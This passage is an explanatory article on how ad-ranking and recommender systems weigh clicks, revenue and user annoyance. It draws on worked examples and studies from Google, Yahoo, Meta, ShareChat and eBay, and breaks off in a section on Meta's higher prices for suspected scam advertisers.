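# Reward design in ad ranking and recommender systems: clicks, engagement and racy or unethical content

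## How ranking systems score content, and why their measures conflict

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large stock of posts, videos or products to show a particular person, and puts them in order. Ad ranking does the same with paid items, which advertisers bid to have shown. Social networks, video sites, search engines and online shops depend on both. Few people scroll to the end of a list, so the ranking rule determines much of what they see. It therefore also influences what publishers and advertisers find worth making.

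Companies judge a ranking by clicks, revenue, viewing time, complaints and the quality of what appears, and these measures often conflict. A sexually suggestive picture or an enraging headline may earn many clicks and also many complaints, and the system has to place it above or below other items. Someone therefore has to decide how many clicks are worth one complaint. That decision is part of the ranking objective, or reward, which is the quantity that engineers build or train the system to maximize.

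### From billions of items to one list

Instagram's Explore page, where people discover photos and videos, selects content in stages. Meta, which owns Instagram, describes the process in *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026. The software first gathers up to 1,500 candidates, such as items similar to those the user has engaged with or items by the same authors. A small neural network cuts these to 100, and a larger, slower network then processes only those.

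For each item, the larger network estimates how likely this user is to take each of a few dozen actions, such as liking it, commenting on it, saving it, following its author, watching more than 95 percent of it, leaving within three seconds, or tapping "Not Interested". These forecasts can be checked against the log of what users later did. Of 1,000 showings with a 3 percent forecast for a click, about 30 should end in one. The share of showings that end in a click is the click-through rate, or CTR. All such actions, along with time spent, are usually called engagement.

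The forecasts then have to become one number, the ranking score. Meta (2023), in an engineering account of Explore, calls the formula for this a value model and gives it in this form:

score = w(click) × P(click) + w(like) × P(like) − w(see less) × P(see less) + …

P is the predicted probability of an action, and w is the weight by which the formula multiplies it. For any set of actions k, the general version is

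score = Σ w_k × p_k

where p_k can also be an expected amount, such as seconds of viewing. A weight is in effect an exchange rate. If a like has a weight of 5 and a click a weight of 1, one expected like makes up for five expected clicks. (Facebook once gave emoji reactions, the angry one included, five times the weight of a like.) The food delivery company DoorDash uses the same kind of formula for product search. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce*, add up the predicted chances of a click, of an addition to the cart and of a purchase, together with a score for how well the product matches the search. Their four weights sum to one, so any weight that the engineers add to purchases has to come off something else.

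The system sorts items by score, then adjusts the list using fixed rules written by engineers. On Explore, these rules filter out or push down potentially harmful items and keep posts by the same author from appearing back to back.

Any change to the formula goes through an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version, others keep the old one, and analysts compare the two groups. Meta says Explore has hundreds of adjustable numbers, including the weights. One way to set them is Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try. Engineers choose a metric to optimise and set limits on how much other metrics may worsen. The search can take more than a month.

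*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, separates a company's objectives into four levels. Company goals, such as revenue and daily active users, are at the top. Team goals come next, and analysts measure them over six to twelve months against users who never received the new features. Launch decisions are third and rest on tests of one or two weeks. The value model, the formula used to rank content, is at the bottom. A claim about what the company "maximises" can be true at one level and false at another, partly because effects can reverse over time. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its formula. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more items than others, but after two years they were less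 active overall. A two-week launch test would probably have favoured dropping the quality terms.

Ads add a bid. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025), which describes the ad system of the professional network LinkedIn, gives the basic score as expected revenue per 1,000 showings:

ad score = bid per click × predicted CTR × 1,000

Most large platforms adjust an ad's score for quality. Instagram computes a "total value score" from the bid, the estimated chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, and an ad quality score that draws on how often people hide the ad and on signs of sensational language. Where ads and ordinary items compete for the same places, the platform needs a way to compare their scores. *UGR* (2026), a paper on ranking in an online shop, ranks each item by its recommendation score plus α times its ad value. The ad value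 is bid × predicted CTR for ads and zero for everything else. The weight α sets how much relevance the shop will give up for a dollar of expected ad revenue.

### Two ads and the price of a hide

Suppose two ads compete for one place and each advertiser bids $1 a click. One ad is racy, and of the people who see it, 3 percent click and 0.8 percent hide it. The other is plain, and 2 percent click and 0.1 percent hide it. Over 1,000 showings, the racy ad is worth 1,000 × 0.03 × $1 = $30 and gets 8 hides, while the plain ad is worth $20 and gets 1 hide.

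The racy ad wins if the platform scores ads only on bids and clicks. To make hides count, the platform has to subtract an amount, h, for each one. The scores per 1,000 showings are then 30 − 8h for the racy ad and 20 − h for the other ad. They are equal when 7h = 10, or h is about $1.43.

| Price of a hide | Racy ad | Plain ad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30.00 | $20.00 | Racy |
| $1.00 | $22.00 | $19.00 | Racy |
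| $1.43 | $18.56 | $18.57 | Practically a tie |
| $2.00 | $14.00 | $18.00 | Plain |

More data on clicks would not help to choose a row. After a billion showings, the platform would know the 3 percent and the 2 percent to several decimal places, but every row of the table would fit those figures as well as before. Other kinds of data can help a little. The company could run a long experiment to measure how many future visits it loses for each hide, then convert those visits into dollars. This would estimate only what a hide costs the company. It would leave out the annoyance of people who hide the ad and come back the next day, and whether to count that annoyance is a decision about the objective.

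The right price for a hide also depends on the bids. In the auction records behind *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026), the average CTR was 1.74 percent, close to the rates in the example, but the average bid was $5.31. If both advertisers bid that much, the break-even price would be about $7.59, so a platform that had fixed the price at $2 would show the racy ad.

The example values each click at the full bid, but many platforms run a generalised second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the lowest bid that would have kept its place. If the ranking score deducts nothing for hides, the racy advertiser would pay about 67 cents a click, and the platform would collect $20 per 1,000 showings. If the score deducts $1 per hide, the racy ad still wins, but its advertiser would pay 90 cents a click, and the platform would collect $27. A deduction too small to change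 the order can therefore raise the platform's income from the ad it is meant to discourage.

### Racy, borderline, violating, unethical

A "racy" item shows sexually suggestive material that stops short of nudity or pornography. Google sells an image classifier that scores racy content separately from pornography. Google Cloud's *Class SafeSearchAnnotation (3.0.0)* gives "skimpy or sheer clothing, strategically covered nudity, lewd or provocative poses" as examples, and puts nudity, pornographic images and sexual activity under "adult".

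Content is "violating" if it breaks a platform's rules and "borderline" if it comes close to breaking them. The same picture can therefore fall into different categories depending on where it appears. A photograph of a model in underwear in a suggestive pose may be allowed as an ordinary post, perhaps as borderline content. As an ad on Facebook or Instagram it is violating, because Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy for advertisers goes beyond the rules for ordinary posts and bars images of people in sexually suggestive positions. A catalogue photograph of the same underwear on a model standing upright might be mildly racy without coming close to breaking the rules.

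Some content is unethical although the rules permit it, and much of it has nothing to do with sex. Examples include clickbait, such as a headline that promises a secret doctors will not reveal above a page with no secret in it, and engagement bait, such as a post that asks for comments just to raise its score. Meta lists both as low-quality content, along with links to pages covered in ads. Its usual remedy is demotion, which means lowering an item's ranking score while leaving the item up. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* covers material that the company considers problematic or low in quality but does not forbid. However, Meta dropped its demotion guideline for borderline content in general in October 2023 and turned to personalised ranking, according to the change log of its *Content Distribution Guidelines*.

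Fraud usually violates platform rules. A fake investment offer breaks the rules of any large platform, but it can look respectable and attract clicks, and few people may hide it because its victims believe it. The hide term from the two-ad example would do little against such an ad.

### Why a click is a poor stand-in

Platforms cannot directly observe whether an item was worth a person's time, so they use proxies, which are measures that stand in for that value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people reply to a post because it angers them and watch addictive videos out of temptation. Hiding an ad, as in the two-ad example, is also a proxy. Of every 1,000 viewers of the racy ad, 992 did not hide it, but some of them may have disliked it and scrolled on.

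Studies repeatedly find a gap between what people say they want and what they engage with or are shown. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distributed coins among news sources and gave significantly more to high-quality ones, but did not engage with those sources more. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American X users with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for posts that the ranking favoured.

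At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, many participants said that predicted engagement and quality scores were negatively related, strongly in some areas and not at all in others. This is hard to measure in a feed that already ranks by both. A low-quality item appears there only if its predicted engagement is very high, so the items users see will show a negative relation even if there is none across all the items the feed could show. The participants still thought the relation was real, and they found it especially strong for political and health content.

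Such a proxy tends to become less reliable when a company optimises hard for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and seen the measures lose their link to inflation. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997. In ranking, the effect comes partly from selection. An item's click rate reflects its worth to the reader plus a discrepancy, which might come from a lurid picture, a withheld fact or a trick. A system that picks the item with the highest click rate out of 1,500 candidates therefore tends to pick one with a large discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved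 that the outcome depends on how the discrepancies are distributed. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, further optimisation harms the real goal, which they call the strong form of the law, while in the weak form it is only useless.

Publishers also adapt to the ranking. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with language models. One model ranked documents, a statistical procedure picked out the five features most closely tied to a top rank, and a second model rewrote some of the losing documents to match the winners. A third model judged quality. After 20 rounds, closeness to the winning profile was a poorer guide to quality in all six subject areas, although the documents mostly did not get worse. The correlations were weak to begin with, and the one for web search fell from 0.20 to about 0.10. Rewriting towards random targets had much less effect in the three areas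 where the team tried it, so the ranking seems responsible for the decline.

### The best available trade-offs

Some options are worse than another on every measure, so rejecting them involves no trade-off. Suppose a third ad would bring $18 and 5 hides per 1,000 showings. The plain ad earns more and annoys fewer people, so the third ad would lose to it at any sensible dollar penalty per hide. Removing all such options leaves the Pareto frontier, which includes both original ads. Choosing a different option on the frontier improves one measure only by worsening another.

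A company that has never looked for the frontier, where improving one measure means worsening another, may still be able to improve quality without that trade-off. At DoorDash, Chen and colleagues compared a model trained only on engagement with one that also learned relevance from labelled examples. The relevance score rose from 0.81 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while the engagement scores hardly changed. In a three-week test on live searches, the new ranking formula raised the rate of additions to the cart by 1.16 percent and the value of orders by 0.5 percent. Relevance and sales naturally go together, since shoppers searching for milk presumably want milk, whereas racy pictures and user comfort do not. Still, a company's first improvements in quality can cost little or even increase profits.

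When two measures conflict, a company can give the second one a weight in the ranking score, such as a penalty when a user hides an item. It can also set a hard limit on the second measure or remove the item.

A weight allows any amount of harm if the gain is large enough, whereas a hard limit does not. At $2 a hide, for example, a racy ad with a CTR of 4 percent would rank first again. A hard limit can also select ads that no weight would. A fourth ad with $24 in revenue and 5 hides would beat the racy ad only if a hide cost more than $2, and the plain ad only if a hide cost less than $1, so no single price selects it. The rule "at most 5 hides per 1,000, then the highest revenue" does. The two methods give more similar results over millions of auctions with many ads to mix. *Blending Advertising with Organic Content in E-commerce via Virtual Bids* (Carrion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats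 a price and a minimum threshold as two forms of one problem, and notes that the threshold is no easier to choose than the price.

Limits used in practice are often less strict than they seem. Google's *About Ad Rank* explains that an ad must reach a minimum score to appear. In its example, seven ads score 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. A minimum of 0 excludes the last three, and a minimum of 40 for the top of the page allows only the first two there. But the score includes the bid, so an advertiser can reach the minimum partly by bidding more, although Google also uses ad quality in setting the minimum.

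Removal takes an item out of the ranking altogether, however high its click rate. Platforms reserve it mostly for content that violates their rules. They have to find that content first, and detection software returns a likelihood. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, for instance, describes separate likelihoods for "racy" and "adult". Someone has to choose the likelihood at which removal starts, and that choice affects how many acceptable pictures are removed for each violating one.

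Companies also set limits on changes to the system as a whole. A guardrail metric is a measure that a change may not worsen beyond a set amount, even if it improves other measures. The limits that Meta's engineers give their search method work this way. If the guardrail on hides is 0.5 percent, a new formula that raises hides by 1 percent fails even if it raises clicks by 2 percent. A formula that raises hides by 0.4 percent passes, and the extra hides don't count against it. Five such launches in a row would raise hides by about 2 percent without breaking the rule, which is one reason to keep a group of users on the old system for longer comparisons.

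### What a system can learn

A company may describe its ranking as "learned" when only part of it is. Nearly all large systems learn their predictions, such as the 3 percent and the 0.8 percent in the two-ad example, but those predictions don't determine how much a hide should count against an ad. *SurvEval* (Yan and Li, 2025) presents a system that learns to predict clicks, viewing time and likes, how far down a list each user will scroll, and how much emphasis to give each prediction task during training. Yet the weights that combine these predictions into an item's value are "manually specified". *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that this is typical, with employees choosing the weights based on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement.

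A system can also learn the weights, as those at Pinterest and some online shops now do, but it needs a target for comparing one set of weights with another. Milli and colleagues derived the best weights for a simple model in which two producers compete for one user. If producers do not try to game the ranking, the best weight for each action is proportional to its faithfulness (how much likelier the user is to take that action on the better item) divided by the noise in predicting it. A like may be more faithful than a click and still deserve less weight, if likes are so rare that they are predicted poorly. If producers do try to game the ranking, they put effort into each action in proportion to its weight and in inverse proportion to how hard it is to fake. These results define the better item as the one the user would value more on reflection. Many companies would rather find the weights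 that keep users coming back, but according to Cunningham and colleagues there is no agreed method. Experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations, and in ordinary usage data the effect of the weights is hard to separate from differences between users.

Carrion and colleagues, at the Chinese online shop JD.com, show how much a learned weight can still depend on a human choice. Their system balances ad revenue against clicks on ads, so it needs a price for each click, which they call a virtual bid. Managers found it hard to set this price in money. The team therefore calculated the best possible result on each measure if the other did not matter. This pair of results is called the utopia point because normally no real ranking reaches it. A search then finds the price that brings the system closest to that point, measuring each shortfall as a fraction of the best result. The data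 determine the price only once this rule is chosen, and the rule treats a 10 percent shortfall in revenue as exactly as bad as a 10 percent shortfall on the click measure. A manager who cared twice as much about revenue would get a different price from the same data.

A company can also learn the final objective, estimating from evidence what users value instead of adding up clicks and likes by its own formula. The evidence often comes from surveys about single items. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop used such surveys, and several had trained models to predict the answers of people they had not asked. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which is low. Even a perfect predictor would depend on the wording of the question. Platforms have asked "Is this post worth your time?" and whether people want to see more posts like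 it. A reader may well find a report of a massacre worth their time but not want to see more posts like it.

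## Search and native advertising: charging for ads that annoy or offend

Search engines sell places beside their results, and advertisers usually pay only when someone clicks. News and email services sell native ads, which look like the articles or messages around them. Companies first sold both kinds of ad through simple auctions and later added terms for ad quality. Google and Yahoo have published results on what some of those terms cost and how users responded.

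### From the highest bid to an adjustable formula

Overture, a company first called GoTo.com and later bought by Yahoo, pioneered search advertising. It gave the top place to whoever offered the most per click. An advertiser could therefore bid $5 for an ad that nobody clicked, pay nothing, and still hold the best place on the page. Google multiplied each bid by the ad's expected CTR. Yahoo had only recently stopped ranking by bid alone when Lahaie and Pennock (2007), in *Revenue Analysis of a Family of Ranking Rules for Keyword Auctions*, compared the two rules. They treated both as cases of one formula:

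score = bid × CTR^q

If q is 0, CTR has no effect and the highest bid wins. If q is 1, the formula is Google's rule. Values above 1 favour frequently clicked ads even more. Since the winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place, q affects prices as well as the order of the ads.

Suppose one advertiser bids $2 for an ad with a CTR of 4 percent, and another bids $3 for an ad with a CTR of 1 percent. They compete for a single ad slot and keep their bids the same under every rule.

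| q | Winner | Price per click | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Revenue per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 bidder | $0.19 | 40 | $7.50 |
| 1 | $2 bidder | $0.75 | 40 | $30 |
| 0.5 | $2 bidder | $1.50 | 40 | $60 |
| 0 | $3 bidder | $2.00 | 10 | $20 |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 doubles the revenue without changing what users see. It brings the two scores closer together, so the winner has to pay more to stay ahead. Below a q of about 0.29, the other ad wins, and users see an ad they click a quarter as often.

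In real auctions, advertisers change their bids when the rule changes. Lahaie and Pennock assumed that bids settle where no advertiser would prefer another's place at that place's price. Under this assumption, they proved that the total CTR of the ads on the page never falls as q rises, and that the combined gain to advertisers and the search engine is greatest when q is 1. The most profitable q depends on the market. If the advertisers who value clicks most also have the ads that people click most, a low q tends to earn more, for the reason the table illustrates.

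Lahaie and Pennock simulated auctions with 13 bidders and 12 places, using Yahoo data for a keyword with more than a million searches a month. The rank correlation between an advertiser's value per click and its CTR was typically about 0.4. Ranking by bid alone earned 25 percent more revenue than Google's rule, but total CTR was 17 percent lower and the combined gain was 9 percent lower. They proposed that a search engine first decide how large a loss in total CTR and combined gain it will accept, then choose the most profitable q within that limit. With a limit of 5 percent on each, the best q was 0.6, which earned 11 percent more than Google's rule.

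But Lahaie and Pennock measured user experience by CTR, so raising q would help a racy ad that many people click, even if many others resent it.

Carrion and colleagues report that the online shop JD.com used an exponent of this kind before it adopted virtual bids. It ranked ads by the bid times the predicted CTR raised to a power, and engineers tuned the power by experiment.

Google added further measures of quality. Trial slides by the US Justice Department (2023), which sued Google for monopolising search, list three components of Google's Quality Score: predicted CTR, the ad's relevance, and the quality of the landing page (the page that opens after a click). Advertisers see grades such as "below average", but according to the slides, Google does not tell them how it calculates Ad Rank, the score that orders the ads, or what Ad Rank their own ads receive.

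These adjustments also affect prices. A Google witness agreed, in testimony quoted in the Justice Department's closing slides (2024), that "tunings" change the weights in the auction formula and can affect what advertisers pay. In August 2024 the court found that Google had profitably raised prices "substantially above the competitive level", according to extracts from the opinion in the Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. One method was "squashing", which the trade publication The Current describes as raising the runner-up's bid so that the winner pays more. Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 in the table has the same effect.

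### How Google measured people learning to ignore ads

People who click on several disappointing ads may stop clicking on ads altogether. Google calls this ads blindness, and the opposite change sightedness. A short A/B test mostly misses both, because habits change slowly and the immediate effect of a new ranking is usually much larger. In a long test, even a small seasonal shift in the immediate effect can hide the change in habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how their team at Google separated the change in habits from the immediate effect.

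The team showed a new version of the ad system to a fixed group of browsers, usually for about three months, while a second group kept the old version. Then both groups got the same version. Any remaining difference in how often the two groups clicked on ads had to come from what they had been shown before.

This design gives no answer until the three months are over, so the team also drew a new third group each day from a large pool of browsers that otherwise had the old version, and showed it the new version for that day. On day 60, for example, the fixed group has had the new version for 59 days, while the browsers in the daily group have hardly ever seen it. The difference in their click rates that day shows how much users in the fixed group have learned so far.

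The team tracked learning in this way for ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. Each time, the willingness to click drifted towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve:

change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−rt))

The eventual change, L, differed between versions, but the learning rate, r, was about the same for all of them. The team's conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes the changes to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, measured by relevance and landing page quality.

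Using these studies, the team built a model that predicts the long-run effect of a change from measures available in a short test. They had few cases to work with, since each one took months, and they found the effects of changes to the look of the page much harder to predict. They thought it unlikely that the results came from peculiarities of long-lived cookies, the small files used to recognise browsers, because there would then be no reason for ad quality to predict the results so well. Because the experiments divided up users, they could not show how advertisers respond, for example by writing better ads.

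As a result, Google altered its ranking formula in 2011 to include the long-term effect of showing an ad, with more emphasis on how satisfied people were after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

Internal slides by Google (2023), which became public as an exhibit in the antitrust trial, give the formula in simple form:

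long-term value = bid × predicted CTR − β

Google calls β the "blindness" cost. It has the same place in the formula as the charge for hides in the two-ad example, but Google estimates it from experiments. The engineers adjusted the terms partly by hand and partly through simulations, then ran long tests to check that the new settings raised long-term revenue. According to the slides, β has two inseparable purposes, since a higher β keeps poor ads off the page and raises the price of the ads that remain.

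In a project called Melting Pot, Google raised β enough to cut the number of ads dramatically. It lost a large amount of revenue in the short term, but revenue recovered after several months, and people searched about 0.4 percent more. As with Facebook's quality terms, a two-week test would probably have wrongly favoured keeping β lower.

The target throughout was Google's own long-term revenue, so β leaves out any offence that does not change how much people search or click.

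### Yahoo's models of offensive ads and ad closes

Yahoo had more direct evidence of annoyance because it let people hide native ads and say why. Zhou, Redi and colleagues (2016) found in *Predicting pre-click quality for native advertisements* that the share of an ad's impressions that users marked as offensive indicated its quality more reliably than CTR did. Many of the ads that users marked as offensive were "provocative" and also attracted clicks.

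Zhou and colleagues wanted to identify such ads before many people had seen them. They asked crowd workers what they liked and disliked in native ads, turned the answers into measurable features of the text, image and advertiser, and trained a model on these features. Trustworthiness, the product, the brand and the layout were among the best predictors. Yahoo deployed an early version of the model, and the rate at which users reported ads as offensive fell.

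Complaints are imperfect evidence because the people who complain differ from those who don't, and advertisers choose who sees their ads. In *Uncovering Bias in Ad Feedback Data*, Bron, Zhou and colleagues (2019) examined two weeks of data from Yahoo's news app, covering about 40 million users and 200,000 ads. Users hid ads about one-sixth as often as they clicked on them. They were more likely to hide an ad if its picture seemed to show a lot of bare skin. In the analysis of ad text, users hid ads for moderately adult products most often and ads for the most adult products less often, perhaps because advertisers aimed the latter at people who would not mind.

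Young men hid more ads than anyone else, and people who read many articles hid fewer. An ad aimed at young men would therefore collect more hides than the same ad shown to everyone. To correct for this, Bron and colleagues fitted a model that predicts hides from features of the ad and the viewer, then left out the viewer features when scoring the ad.

They replayed past auctions to test two ways of using the scores. One rule multiplied each ad's expected revenue by the probability that the user would not hide it. It prevented 17 to 18 percent of hides but lost 29 to 37 percent of revenue. That loss looks larger than the rule should cause. If an ad has a 1 percent chance of being hidden, the rule lowers its score by only 1 percent, so choosing another ad should reduce expected revenue by about 1 percent at most. The hide probabilities in the test must have been much higher than real ones,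 perhaps because the team rescaled them.

The other rule limited the revenue lost in each auction. With a limit of 10 percent, the system considered only ads worth at least 90 percent as much as the most profitable one, and chose the ad that users were least likely to hide. This prevented about 20 percent of hides with the corrected scores and about 12 percent with the uncorrected ones. With a limit of 1 percent, the correction made little difference, which suggests that all kinds of users dislike the worst ads.

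A limit like this is least effective against the most profitable annoying or offensive ads. In the two-ad example, the plain ad earns a third less than the racy one, so a 10 percent limit would leave the racy ad in place.

Yahoo next tried a charge in live auctions. *Ad Close Mitigation for Improved User Experience in Native Advertisements* (Silberstein et al., 2019) describes work on a system that showed billions of native ads a day. People closed ads less often than they clicked on them, but the two rates were the same order of magnitude, especially in Yahoo Mail. The team trained a model to predict the probability that a user would close an ad, and subtracted the expected cost of a close from each ad's score, as in the two-ad example.

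The cost of one close, c, represents its hidden long-term harm to the business. The team kept total revenue loss within a preset limit, so managers could decide how much revenue to give up for fewer closes without knowing the exact cost of a close. In the live test, closes fell by more than 20 percent and revenue by less than 0.4 percent.

The charge also gives advertisers a reason to improve. If S is the runner-up's score, the lowest bid that keeps the winner's place is

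price per click = (S + c × close rate) / CTR

If c were 50 cents, an advertiser would pay an extra 25 cents per click for an ad with a CTR of 2 percent and a close rate of 1 percent. Halving the close rate would save the advertiser 12.5 cents per click. An advertiser could thus compare the clicks a lurid picture brings with the amount it adds to the price.

However, whether someone closes an ad depends on the person as well as the ad. Zendel, Fyodorov and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging User Email Actions to Improve Ad-Close Prediction*, found that Yahoo Mail users over 60 closed ads at about three times the average rate, and those aged 40 or under at about half the average rate. Users were twice as likely as average to close an ad if they had recently deleted a message, and about 32 times as likely if they had just closed another ad. The team suggested that users who had deleted a message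 might be in a "cleaning" mood.

Yahoo's predictions of which ads users would close improved when recent email actions and a few other details, such as age, were added. Given one ad that a user closed and one that a user left open, the new model would rank the pair correctly about 92 percent of the time, up from 85 percent. Better predictions apply the charge more precisely to ads that people are about to close. But they keep the charge low when the same ads are shown to someone who dislikes them and never uses the close button.

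### Where quality and revenue stop agreeing

Hohnhold and colleagues concluded from Google's experiments that "more ads equals more money" is misguided in the long run. If showing fewer, better ads always paid for itself, a company that cared only about profit would protect its users anyway, and the choice of exchange rate would matter much less. Other experiments support their conclusion in some conditions and contradict it in others.

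*The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption* (Iizuka, Seki and Kato, 2021) reports one of the more encouraging results, from the Japanese news app Gunosy. The experiment changed the articles around the ads but not the ads. Three experts from the company's content team chose articles that were credible, accurate and free of vulgarity or exaggeration, with headlines that matched the text. For a month, the app put these articles in the top three places for a randomly chosen group, in a test on the scale of a million users. Ad sales per user rose by 3.6 percent on iPhones and 5.6 percent on Android phones. On Android, people clicked on ads 3.2 percent more often, and those who clicked were 4.3 percent more likely to buy or sign up.

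Clicks on articles fell by 3 to 4 percent, so an editor judged on those clicks would have rejected a change that the advertising department would have welcomed. Iizuka and colleagues suggest that lurid articles may draw attention away from the ads, or that good articles may make readers trust the service more. The gain varied by product, and sign-ups or purchases through ads for dating apps and cars did not rise.

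The number of ads presents a harder conflict. Sagtani, Jhawar and colleagues (2024), in *Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace*, studied it at ShareChat, an Indian social network with 180 million monthly users. In one test the app put posts in random order with ads in fixed places, and people became more likely to leave the feed right after an ad. The team then trained a system to choose how many ads to show and where, using this reward:

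reward = s × user satisfaction + (1 − s) × advertising value

The weights within each part came from data. For satisfaction, the team looked for the combination of signals that best tracked whether people came back the next day. Leaving the app after an ad received a weight of −1.23, and a like, share or download received 0.60. But the team had to choose the value of s. The system showed no ads when s was 1 and as many as it could when s was 0. Sagtani and colleagues tested three values in between for two weeks on about 5 million daily users. They compared the results with an existing system that adjusted ads to each person's recent activity.

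| Weight on satisfaction, s | Revenue | Time spent | Likes, shares and downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +1.65% | No clear change | −0.24% |
| 0.8 | +1.45% | +0.14% | No clear change |
| 0.9 | +0.20% | +0.22% | No clear change |

At 0.8 and 0.9, both revenue and time spent improved, so the old system had missed easy gains. After those gains, more revenue meant less time spent. ShareChat chose 0.8 and launched the new system for all its users.

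The new system generally showed fewer ads to users who were becoming less active, but more to those who seemed most likely to quit. More ads could hardly lower their satisfaction further, so the system collected what revenue it could before they left. Concern for future revenue gives a company no reason to protect users it expects to lose.

On Facebook, even people who stay seem to react little to the number of ads. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American users to install a browser extension. For one group, the extension hid enough ads to cut the ad share of the feed by 82 percent. These people spent only 6 percent more time on Facebook and looked at 9 percent more content, and the effect had not grown after nineteen weeks. A separate nine-year Facebook experiment found a similarly weak response.

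If Facebook cut ads this much for everyone, people would see about a fifth as many ads, even allowing for the extra content. Advertisers would have to pay about five times as much per ad to keep Facebook's revenue the same. Google could halve its mobile ads without losing money because searchers had been learning to ignore them and it is paid by the click. Facebook users don't stay much longer when they see fewer ads.

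The relevance of ads mattered more than their number. For another group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ones that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Clicks on ads fell sharply, and in the long run active time fell by 13 percent. So Facebook has a strong commercial reason to show ads that suit the viewer and only a weak one to show fewer ads. Neither change affected how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks, which suggests that time spent on Facebook is a poor measure of how much people value it.

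The case that revenue and users' interests agree in the long run is therefore strongest for irrelevant ads and disappointing landing pages, because people learn from them to stop clicking. It is weaker for ads that annoy some people but keep attracting clicks from others. Yahoo's test dealt most directly with that problem, and it found that users closed ads less often, with a very small loss of revenue. A search engine also loses less business by making its service worse if its users and advertisers have few alternatives.

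### Ad-quality signals in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems learn more of their quality measures from user behaviour. *Towards Quality Ad Selection*, by Chaudhary, Nejati and colleagues, describes a filter that eBay tested for its search ads and presented in 2025. Before the final ranking, the filter removes ads that buyers seem unlikely to want.

The filter first estimates how often people click on each ad and how often they buy. Since a new ad has little data, it starts from what is typical for the country:

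estimated CTR = (clicks + a) / (showings + a + b)

The constants a and b come from other ads in that country. An ad with no showings gets the country's typical rate, and its own record counts for more as showings accumulate. This stage removes ads below a minimum.

The next stage compares each ad with others in the same country and product category, because people are much more likely to click on ads for phone cases than for sofas. It includes only ads shown often enough to expect one click, which means more than 200 showings in a category with a CTR of 0.5 percent. The team labelled the worst of these ads as low-performing and trained models to recognise similar ones.

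In a two-week live test, showings of low-performing ads fell by about 20 percent and total showings by 0.55 percent. Clicks hardly changed, so the CTR rose by 0.51 percent. Sales per showing rose by about 1 percent, although that could have been chance.

eBay's definition of quality rests on clicks and purchases, with no separate measure of annoyance. A misleading picture that attracts clicks could help an ad through the filter, although the purchase rate provides some protection, since people who click out of curiosity often don't buy. Other companies use signals that are closer to a complaint. Chaudhary and colleagues cite a model for ads in Google's feeds that predicts how often people will dismiss an ad and what their experience will be after a click. Another system they describe learns from ads that users cross out and from survey ratings.

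Researchers are still working on how an auction should account for users' future behaviour. PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift* describes a mathematical model by Yang Cai of Yale and three Google researchers that weighs an auction's revenue against the user's later engagement. β in Google's older slides has a similar purpose.

Google has begun to use complaints about advertisers as well as reactions to single ads. On June 12, 2026, it extended its Limited Ad Serving policy to more situations on its search pages, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). If users persistently and disproportionately report that an advertiser fails to meet their expectations, Google may limit how often its ads appear for certain searches. The limit applies to the whole account, so the advertiser can't avoid it by replacing one ad. Google has not published how many complaints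 trigger the limit. It expects to finish introducing the policy in 2028.

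## Meta's scam ads: higher prices for suspected fraud and a limit on lost revenue

In 2024 Meta began charging higher prices to advertisers it suspected of fraud, much as Yahoo had added a charge to its auctions for ads that people were likely to close. The details come from internal documents that staff in Meta's finance, legal, engineering, lobbying and safety teams wrote over about four years. Reuters reported on the documents in November and December 2025, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

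### A ban at 95 percent and a surcharge below it

Before an auction, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if this probability is at least 95 percent. Below that, Meta lets likely scammers bid but charges them more to win. Staff call this surcharge a "penalty bid".

If Meta's fraud estimates are accurate and it can only ban an advertiser or do nothing, a 95 percent threshold for bans makes sense when one wrongful ban is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. Among 100 advertisers with a 90 percent probability of fraud, about 90 are fraudsters, but all 100 stay. The surcharge gives Meta a third option, which makes a high threshold easier to defend.

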